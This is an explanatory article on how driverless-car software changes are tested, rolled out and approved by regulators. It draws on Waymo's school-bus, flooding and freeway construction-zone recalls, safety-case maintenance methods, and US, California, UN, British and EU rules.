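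Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, had meanwhile recorded 12 violations by October and asked Waymo to act. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the total had reached 19, with five violations after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

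That was premature, because the cars involved may not have had the hotfix yet. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it. But the district had good reason to feel misled, since Waymo had told it about the updates by letter on the day the installation began.

The head of NHTSA's defects office then emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and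 reported no collisions.

### Why a regression test might miss it

Waymo has not published the tests it ran on the August release. NHTSA asked for them in December 2025, along with every related simulation and design change since March 2020, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Without them, outsiders can only work out what a suitable test would have needed.

To catch this failure, a regression test would have needed to include a stopped school bus and keep running after the car stopped. A scenario that ended when the car stopped would have passed, because the cars often did stop. Engineers would have had to define success as staying stopped until the bus withdrew its arm. The simulated bus would also have had to move and signal realistically enough for the new prediction method to make the same mistake as on the road.

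Such a test is harder to think of when features interact. Engineers could have found the new predictions better on average, and checked that cars still got out of the way of buses and still stopped for stop arms. Each test could have passed, because the fault appeared only when the software was both stopping the car for a vehicle and making way for that vehicle. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 groups of three, too many for anyone to design a good scenario for each.

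Engineers can narrow this down by asking which features use the output they have changed. Here they would have found the feature for priority vehicles. They could then have looked for situations in which a car should stay in such a vehicle's way, most obviously when a school bus is loading children. This is easy to see in hindsight, but predictions about other road users affect nearly everything a driverless car does, so the list of features to check would have been long.

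A later recall may have involved a similar conflict. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The company told regulators that the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. If a car entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard, the software could still have passed separate tests of avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes.

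Comparing releases also can't reveal a mistake that both make. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the August defect, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had some other explanation. The district's count starts on 19 August, weeks before the release was in wide use. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, which suggests that at least one came before the release existed. NewsNation describes videos from Austin in which cars drove past the bus's first stop arm before stopping, which doesn't sound like the defect in the recall. If the previous release made the same error, a regression test would have shown no difference.

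After an incident like this, a company normally adds the new scenarios to its library. This is sensible, but the library gradually fills with problems that engineers have already solved. Engineers also tune the software until it passes. Suppose 20 candidate releases would each independently fail 1 per cent of situations on the road. On a library of 2,300 scenarios, they would average 23 failures, but the best would have only about 14 by chance. If the company picks that release, it will have measured a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent for software that still fails 1 per cent of situations on the road.

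The usual way to prevent developers from tuning a system to its tests is to keep a separate set of scenarios that they never see, and to replace those scenarios regularly. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo doesn't treat its hillclimbing metrics as a formal target for optimisation. That helps, but people who see the same scores before every release will still learn which changes raise them.

### Violations after the fix

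In December, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). By mid-January the Austin district had recorded 24 violations, five more than in November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district complained that the violations had continued after both the November update and the December recall, which were the same fix because the recall added no new software.

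The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, opened an inquiry that month. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

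This failure differed from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car and asked for help, so a test of the software alone could have passed. To catch the problem, Waymo would have had to test the remote worker too, with the same camera view and time pressure. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the full inquiry could take 12 to 14 months.

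Five human drivers also passed that bus, so doing better than human drivers is a low standard, and Waymo may not have met even that in the autumn. Austin's district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, and Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3 per cent of the total. Its cars were better than local drivers only if they made up more than 0.3 per cent of the traffic that met stopped buses, and the ticket counts can't show whether they did.

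Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet encounters far more school buses than any one driver. But the fleet's cars share software, so one successful correction should reach all of them.

### How to tell whether the fix worked

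In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that it has fixed a problem.

Engineers could replay the 12 encounters that led to citations. Passing all of them would show that the new software can handle those 12, but even if they were a random sample of such encounters, 12 passes couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in five. Engineers would also have to check that the fix hadn't broken anything else. The old feature existed for a reason. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to move the car. Nothing connects that incident to the school bus fix, but engineers need to test whether a car that is now more likely to stay stopped will still move for an ambulance behind it.

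Tickets in Austin give some evidence of whether the fix worked on the road. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, there would have been about nine in the roughly six school weeks from 17 November to mid-January, and there were five. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer about one time in nine, so it was too early to tell whether the fix had helped. But by early March the district had issued only 25 tickets in total. If each violation led to one ticket, there were six violations in the roughly 13 school weeks since 17 November, which is too far below the 19 or 20 expected at the old rate to put down to luck.

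Something had therefore improved, unless the cars were meeting far fewer buses, but the November fix may not have been the cause. Waymo also collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals, and it could have changed both the software and the remote workers' instructions afterwards.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

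NHTSA's statement is hard to reconcile with Austin's tickets, most of which came before the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin. NHTSA may have reports from Waymo or other cities that the public hasn't seen, or it may have left out many of the early violations. NHTSA will also use its query to look for the causes of the later incidents, since a mistake by a remote worker would need a different remedy from a software fault.

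Waymo could answer much of this with its own data. Peña told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. By the 3/n limit, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters. The fleet could collect that many in a few weeks, perhaps before the next release. The buses would need to have their stop arms out, and enough of the encounters would need to involve a long wait or another priority vehicle nearby, because easy encounters would provide little evidence about the situation that caused the recall.

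## Change control and staged release

Change control is the procedure a company uses to describe, assess, approve and record a change before using it. Regression tests are part of it, but the company also has to decide which tests a change needs, who judges the results and how many cars get the new software first.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren (2022) describes a six-step procedure for managing changes, drawn from good practice in other industries: identify and plan, assess, review, test, implement, and monitor and close. Perren, who works at the British transport research company TRL, wrote it for officials who change Britain's rules on automated vehicles, but a company changing its software can follow the same steps. A "change owner" is responsible for each change until it is complete, a "change manager" decides how strictly to apply the procedure, and a board reviews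 the plan.

A hypothetical company runs Release 8 of its driving software on 50 cars in one city. Its staff notice that the cars are slow to recognise people pushing prams, so its engineers retrain the software that detects pedestrians and call the result Release 9.

### The request and its class

The change owner writes down what will change, why, on which cars, and how to reverse it. Staff can only do this if they recognise that something is a change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists as changes retrained models and new sensors, but also new users, changes to a cloud service and newly discovered hazards. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that developers have an established way to describe where their cars drive, but not how they run the service. They may therefore fail to treat a new role for remote staff as a change. Exponent recommends a written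 "concept of operations", which it also helps clients to produce.

The company then classifies the change by the harm it could do rather than by the size of the edit. Altering one number could make a car ignore faint signs of a pedestrian, while a thousand new lines of code might only redesign the passenger screen. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system for changes to core behaviour. The change to the pedestrian detector belongs in the highest class, even though the engineers expect an improvement, because a worse detector could kill someone.

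### Tracing the damage

The company's safety case includes this branch, again with invented figures:

- G5. The car stops in time for a pedestrian who crosses ahead of it.
  - G6. In at least 999 encounters out of 1,000, the detector notices a pedestrian within 0.8 seconds of their coming into view.
    - Sn4. In 50,000 recorded encounters, Release 8's detector was late 40 times.
  - G7. Once the detector notices someone, the car brakes hard enough to stop in time.
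    - Sn5. The car passed braking tests on a wet track.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide safety case maintenance into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers start from the evidence that the change calls into question and follow the argument upwards to the claims that depend on it. The evidence in Sn4 describes the old detector, so claim G6 has lost its only support. That puts claim G5 in doubt, along with the top-level claim that the whole system is safe.

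A change to a definition can also affect every claim below it that relies on it. The definition of "Release 8" applies to the entire tree, so changing it makes everything suspect at first. Engineers then decide which items the change affects. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that a change has no impact, because if that decision is wrong, engineers can miss the rest of the damage.

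*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each part of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". For the new detector, the marks might be:

| Evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sn1, tests of the backup computer | Reuse | The backup computer doesn't use the detector |
| Sn2, simulated cyclists at roundabouts | Recheck | The simulator copies the old software's delay in noticing cyclists |
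| Sn3, trial of remote staff | Recheck | Cars may ask for help more often |
| Sn4, recorded pedestrians | Revise | The test used the old detector |
| Sn5, braking tests | Reuse | The brakes and their software are the same |

Engineers could easily miss the effect on Sn2. If the retrained software also detects cyclists, the delay built into the simulator is out of date, but nothing in the tree connects that delay to the detector. The tree shows which evidence supports which claim but not how one piece of evidence depends on another, a limitation Kelly and McDermid acknowledge. Engineers need a separate record of those dependencies.

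In the recovery phase, engineers work downwards from the highest damaged claim. They can weaken the claim, restrict the conditions in which it applies or find new evidence. The company chooses to find new evidence, so it replays the 50,000 encounters, and the new detector is late only 30 times. It also repeats the cyclist measurements and the trial of remote staff. If it had repaired the argument by changing the design, it would have had to trace the effects of that change too.

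Some safety arguments still hold after losing part of their evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a reactor control system must respond within five seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. When engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, the test result still supports the claim by a wide margin. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone. Like a crumple zone, it offers less protection after each impact, which is a problem for software that changes every few weeks.

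### Automating the search

*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, found that companies still maintained safety cases by hand, which was expensive and prone to error. It also found that the proposed methods overestimate how much of a safety case a change affects.

Researchers have tried to automate the search with "dynamic" safety cases connected to test tools and vehicle data. Cheng, Doan and colleagues did this for a factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking (*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, 2022). They expressed evidence and assumptions as formulas or measurements, and added searchable tags such as "braking distance". One assumption was that a false alarm is harmless, because whatever is following the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop. If the factory buys faster vehicles that need more room to brake, the formula for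 that assumption can become false, and the software then highlights it.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a similar system. After an update or a persistent warning from the vehicle, engineers decide whether each doubtful claim needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Software can repeat the checks that take little effort, while people handle the claims with the highest stakes. This could save a lot of work, but software can only follow recorded connections, so it would miss the delay in the cyclist simulator as easily as a person would.

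Tracing the effects of a change is much harder when one neural network does several jobs. A network that detects pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights usually shares many parameters across all three tasks, so retraining it to detect prams may change how it classifies a red light. Engineers can sometimes prevent this by freezing the shared parameters and retraining only the final layers that deal with pedestrians. The network's other outputs then stay the same for any given image, though pedestrian detection may improve less than if the whole network were retrained.

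That option isn't available if a single network turns sensor data directly into driving, as in the "end-to-end" approach of the British company Wayve. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Wayve's system as its case study, and assesses changes by looking at hazards, functions and situations of use. Engineers can therefore begin with what the car does instead of which component changed. But they still must test the car to find out which behaviours changed, so the quality of the impact analysis depends on whether the tests include the right situations.

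### Approval with limits

The new detector was late 30 times instead of 40, but the board also has to check whether the old detector was on time in any of those 30 cases. It can then approve the release with limits in case the tests missed something.

Favarò and colleagues describe four such limits at Waymo:

- **Conditions.** The company can leave out a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, until it has more confidence in it.
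- **Speed of rollout.** Each release has a plan for how quickly it spreads through the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start.
- **Total mileage.** A cap on the fleet's miles limits how many people a hidden flaw can hurt.
- **Share of miles in each city.** Two cities may both have rain that the car can handle, but one may have more of it, or less predictable weather.

Suppose a release has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that injures someone once every million miles. If the release is capped at 200,000 miles, the expected number of injuries from the flaw is 0.01. If it runs for eight weeks on a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the expected number is 1.6.

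The limits also determine what the company can learn. Even with close monitoring, a month of driving in a dry city provides no evidence about how the system drives in rain.

### How many miles the first stage needs

By the formula behind the 3/n limit, a fleet needs about 700,000 miles for an even chance of seeing an event that happens once every million miles, and 3 million for a 95 per cent chance. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the first stage would take this long:

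| Share of the fleet with the new release | Even chance of seeing the event | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 weeks | 75 weeks |
| 5% | 3.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 25% | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 29 hours | 5 days |

A company that tries a release on 1 per cent of its cars for a week has only a 4 per cent chance of seeing the event, so it would learn almost nothing about this flaw from a clean week. Waymo's gradual rollout also failed to catch the school bus defect.

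A small first stage is still useful because it limits the harm while staff respond. Suppose they spot the flaw the first time it causes an event, then take a week to find the cause and withdraw the release. They should expect four more events in that week if every car has the release, but there is only a 4 per cent chance of another event if 1 per cent of cars have it.

### Safety performance indicators

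Companies can learn faster whether a claim holds in service by using safety performance indicators, which count warning signs that are far more common than injuries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking these indicators to claims and setting alert thresholds, so that developers can keep a safety case valid as the system changes.

For G6, the indicator is the share of pedestrians that the car detects late. The company runs Release 9 on five of its cars for two weeks, in which they drive about 10,000 miles and encounter, say, 20,000 pedestrians. G6 allows 20 late detections, but the cars record 34. If G6 were true, a count that high would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. The claim is almost certainly false, and the company has learned this before anyone was hurt. The same five cars would have needed 12 years to drive 3 million miles.

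Engineers can measure this indicator by going back through the recording after a car has recognised someone, to find when that person came into view. But this leaves out anyone the detector never noticed, so a detector that missed some people completely could still score well. The company needs an independent check, such as a different sensor or staff who review a sample of the recordings.

Staff find that most of the 34 pedestrians were carrying umbrellas, which rarely appeared in the recorded encounters. The company puts Release 8 back on the five cars, records the reason and starts a new request for a detector trained on more rainy days. If the indicator had stayed within its limit, the company would have moved to 15 cars and then all 50. It would close the change only after reviewing the results, as Perren recommends.

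Going back to an old release isn't automatically safe. Release 8's safety case covered a fleet of at most 50 cars, so it wouldn't support going back to that release if the fleet had since grown past that limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* therefore includes the controls for reversing an update in the safety argument.

Indicators are also useful when nobody has changed the system. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that warns British train drivers of danger. The safety case assumes that drivers will respond to it, but if it sounds too often, they may start to cancel it by instinct. A railway that measured how often drivers cancelled the buzzer without slowing down might discover this before a crash.

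### What the update rules require

The law requires some of this procedure in countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). UNECE is the United Nations body that oversees international vehicle regulations. The European Union has made the regulation part of its approval process for whole vehicles.

A manufacturer needs a certificate for its system of managing software updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time. UNECE requires the manufacturer to have procedures for:

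- identifying every version of the software and the hardware it runs on;
- finding out which other systems interact with the updated one;
- confirming that the update is compatible with each target vehicle's last known configuration;
- assessing whether the update affects an approved system or adds, changes or disables a function;
- checking whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle.

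The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. It must show how it ensures that installing an over-the-air update while someone is driving would not affect safety. Some changes also need an outside authority's consent. A newer version of the regulation ties updates for cars already on the road to software identification numbers for the relevant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

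The British government's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, names ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard. The standard covers the organisation that makes updates, each update project, the assembly of the software package and the campaign that delivers it to vehicles, but not the development of the vehicle's functions (ISO, 2023). A company could therefore follow ISO 24089 in full and still send the intended vehicles a pedestrian detector that works badly. Regulation 156 goes further by requiring verification and validation, but a manufacturer still needs a safety case to show that it ran the right tests.

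### The flooded road

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that a vehicle in service should always have a valid safety argument. This is demanding because engineers may need months to fix the software after a claim in the argument turns out to be false. Until then, the company can comply only by restricting or stopping the service.

Waymo restricted its service after an incident on 20 April 2026, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One of its cars, unoccupied, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

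That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had the restrictions. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

In Kelly and McDermid's terms, Waymo repaired its argument by restricting the conditions. This took only hours because it required no retraining. The restrictions make a car less likely to meet a flood, but they don't change what it does when it meets one. A burst water main could flood a road on a dry day, when no weather forecast would keep the cars away. Waymo can judge how well the restrictions work by counting how often its cars still encounter deep water.

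Restrictions also cost a company business, so managers have a reason to lift them early. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence they will need to lift a restriction. Zoox reserves the option to restrict, pause or ground its fleet while it reduces an unexpected risk.

### Delay, drift and self-classification

Critics can fairly object that change control delays repairs. Nouri (2026) accepts in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* that essential safety work may slow updates. The thesis, supported by Volvo Cars, explores using language models, with safeguards, to speed up hazard analysis, programming and monitoring.

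Suppose a flaw injures someone once every 10 million miles, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Testing a fix for four more weeks would mean 1.6 more injuries on average. But suppose a rushed fix has a one-in-ten chance of adding a fault that injures someone once every million miles, and staff need three weeks to find and remove it. Rushing would then cause 1.2 injuries on average. These figures are close enough that a slightly different estimate would reverse the decision, so neither speed nor caution is always safer. If the company can restrict the service immediately, it can reduce the harm from the old flaw while it tests the fix.

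Small losses can also add up despite change control if engineers check each update only against a fixed limit. Suppose the detector usually takes 0.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian, and each of six updates adds 0.05 seconds. Each update passes the check because the detector still meets the limit of 0.8 seconds. After the sixth, the margin is gone, and a car at 40 mph travels over five metres further before it starts to brake. The company could prevent this by keeping a running total of the added delay beside G6 and requiring a full review once updates have used half the margin.

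A harder problem is that developers usually classify their own changes, and an engineer with a deadline has a reason to call a change minor. Perren acknowledges that a relaxed procedure leaves less of an audit trail. A change wrongly called minor will therefore have fewer records that could reveal the mistake.

Fixed rules would help, such as one that classes retraining any network that affects driving as a major change. The company could also have someone outside the project choose the class, and ask independent assessors to reclassify a random sample of minor changes. If the assessors moved many of them into a higher class, the company would know that the original classifications had been too lenient.

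## When a change needs new approval from a regulator

Regulators also have to classify changes. Reviewing every update would delay urgent repairs, but without any review, companies would be the only judges of their own work. Each set of rules therefore specifies which changes the operator may make without approval.

### Federal rules in the United States

Under US federal law, an operator can make nearly all changes to an automated vehicle without new approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a vehicle or its software before it goes on the road. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so a company can retrain its driving model and install it across the fleet without asking the agency first. Its main legal duty arises later, if it finds a safety defect.

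A recall usually comes after the software has been updated, as one of Waymo's earlier recalls shows. Its cars sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and other thin barriers, and had at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA asked about the crashes in May 2024. Waymo released an update that November, finished installing it in late December and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo didn't need approval for either version of the software.

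NHTSA can require companies to provide information. Waymo filed its recall over flooded roads before it had a final remedy, so NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. But Waymo doesn't need the agency's approval to install the remedy. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would set federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

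### California's seven changes

California requires a permit before a company can offer driverless vehicles to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need an amended permit first:

- operating at a different level of automation;
- driving on a new type of road;
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the one on the permit;
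- driving in a new area;
- removing a restriction, such as one on fog or construction zones;
- adding a new make or model of vehicle;
- changing the days or hours of operation.

A company that wants to make one of these changes must submit an updated description of its safety case. It must also drive at least 25,000 test miles (250,000 for heavy trucks) across the intended operational design domain. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review the safety case.

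Those miles can reveal common mistakes, but they are too few to show much about how often the car crashes. Human drivers in the insurance institute's study had about four reportable crashes per million miles. A car that crashed at the same rate would have a 90 per cent chance of finishing 25,000 miles without a reportable crash.

Software updates are not on the list. A company can retrain its main driving model, make its cars drive more assertively or triple its fleet without a new application. If it changes its remote assistants, it must notify the DMV within ten business days but doesn't have to wait for a response. California also requires manufacturers to certify that they will provide software updates at least once a year or as necessary to improve safety.

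The limit on speed is measured from the permit, not from the previous release, so a company can't get round it with a series of small increases. It is still generous, because a car with a permit for 50 mph could go up to 65 mph on the same type of road without new approval, with 69 per cent more kinetic energy. The rule on hours is oddly strict by comparison, since, read literally, it requires approval to shorten hours as well as to extend them.

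The DMV can also now restrict the roads, weather, hours or fleet size on a permit instead of suspending the whole service, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Some of the new provisions took effect at once and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules may still change. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters have vowed legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

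To carry paying passengers in California, a company needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as a DMV permit. After the DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval before it could open in San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo filed that request on 28 January 2026 and supplemented it on 15 May, and CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August, 198 days after the original filing.

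### Type approval, Britain and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must report any later change in the details recorded in the approval. If the change needs no new tests, the authority revises the documents. If it needs further tests or inspections, the authority may extend the approval. If the change is too large for an extension, the manufacturer has to apply for a new approval. UN vehicle regulations work in much the same way. In autumn 2026, for example, the Dutch authority reviewed and approved a Tesla software update with stricter driver monitoring before drivers received it.

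A manufacturer can change more without new approval if the approved description is less detailed. If the description gives the car's top speed but not how the pedestrian detector works, retraining the detector may not change anything in the description. The UN rules on software updates reduce this gap by requiring manufacturers to check whether each update affects an approved system, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement.

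UN rules on automated driving long covered only narrow functions, such as keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. In January 2026 a UNECE working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the full vehicle forum for a vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about January 2027. Under the draft, an authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its safety case and test the vehicle. The manufacturer would also have to keep monitoring the vehicle in service.

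Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires prior approval, which the government can give only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The official safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation covers particular features, places and circumstances, so a company couldn't extend it to motorways on its own. The company remains responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard, and ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail about updates to later regulations.

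The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification". A change to a high-risk AI system counts as one if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again, though for many systems it can carry out the assessment itself. Cars are mostly outside these provisions because vehicle law covers them. (The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose AI models.)

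| Rules | What the operator may change alone | What needs approval or assessment first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Nearly everything | Departures from a federal equipment standard | In force; Congress has a bill to add standards for automated driving |
| California | Software, driving style, fleet size | The seven listed changes | Adopted April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| EU and UN type approval | Changes that leave the approved particulars intact | Changes that need an extension or a new approval | In force; the general UN regulation could apply from about January 2027 |
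| Britain | Mostly left to later regulations | New features, places or circumstances | Act passed in 2024; the government planned the full scheme for the second half of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Planned changes, and others that don't affect compliance or purpose | Substantial modifications | High-risk duties originally due in August 2026; amendments aimed to delay them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

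### Waymo goes onto the freeway

Waymo needed approval for freeway driving in California and had it long before it offered the service. In March 2024 the CPUC let it carry passengers at up to 65 mph on highways in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area. According to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*, the grounds were Waymo's "attention to continuous evaluation and improvement" of its technology and safety practices. Los Angeles transport officials had asked for hearings on disputed facts, but the CPUC refused because it saw no important factual dispute that hearings would resolve.

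Those grounds concern how Waymo managed safety, not how its cars would respond to a row of traffic cones. Waymo opened freeways to riders 20 months later, in November 2025, and could update the software freely in the meantime.

It started in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Press accounts differ on some of the later dates. The dates below for the first recall come from Waymo's own filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those for the autumn incidents come from the second recall's documents, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

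| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts its review, and restricts freeway driving until staff have improved how the cars deal with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
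| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until engineers find and fix the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on recall 26E-035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install the software remedy |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 June | All its cars capable of driverless operation have the remedy |
| 29 July | Riders return to freeways, starting in Phoenix |
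| 1 October to 6 November | Cars are involved in eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents follow |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E-086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

According to the filing, the cars began returning to freeways five weeks before public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, the date several reports give for the return. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, describes a gradual return for riders who had joined an interest list. The filing also records restrictions after the April incidents, which some reports leave out when they call November's pause the second.

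Waymo aimed each repair at the failure before it. After the April incidents, it improved its handling of closures planned by road authorities. The broader June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for its remote staff to help more when a car entered a construction zone.

The cars were still entering closed lanes in the autumn. On 5 November three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, weaving slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to pass, moving briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its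 Robotaxis*, had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed back when he first met one.

California's order followed five days later. The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It nevertheless suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. As of 30 November, it had no permanent remedy for the second recall.

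### What the record on city streets established

At the time of the June recall, Waymo reported more than 170 million driverless miles and 13 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to The Next Web. This record was evidence about injuries on surface streets, and it gave some reason to think that the cars would avoid an obstacle they had detected on a freeway. But it was almost no evidence of whether they would recognise a closed lane at 65 mph.

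Freeway crash reports did not help either. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* found that federal data at the time of the recall included only four incidents involving Waymos on or near Phoenix-area freeways, none in a construction zone.

Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding collisions that the traffic-break incident probably wouldn't have ended very badly. The 11 incidents in the second recall support him a little, since Waymo reported no collisions in any of them. But with only 11 incidents, the true collision rate for such incidents could still be nearly one in four. Construction workers rely on drivers to stay out of a closed lane altogether, and may be standing where a driver has little time to react.

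Time without an incident was also misleading. The earliest incident in the second recall came at least 98 days after the repaired cars began to return, so someone who judged the repair in September might have concluded that it had worked. The relevant evidence is the number and variety of closures the cars had encountered by then, but Waymo doesn't publish either.

### What California wants to see

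To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The rules don't specify how much evidence is enough, so the department has to decide.

Waymo can still collect some of this evidence on California freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) specifies that the order applies to the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, although the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo could neither operate nor test there. Waymo says it is continuing to test with specialists behind the wheel.

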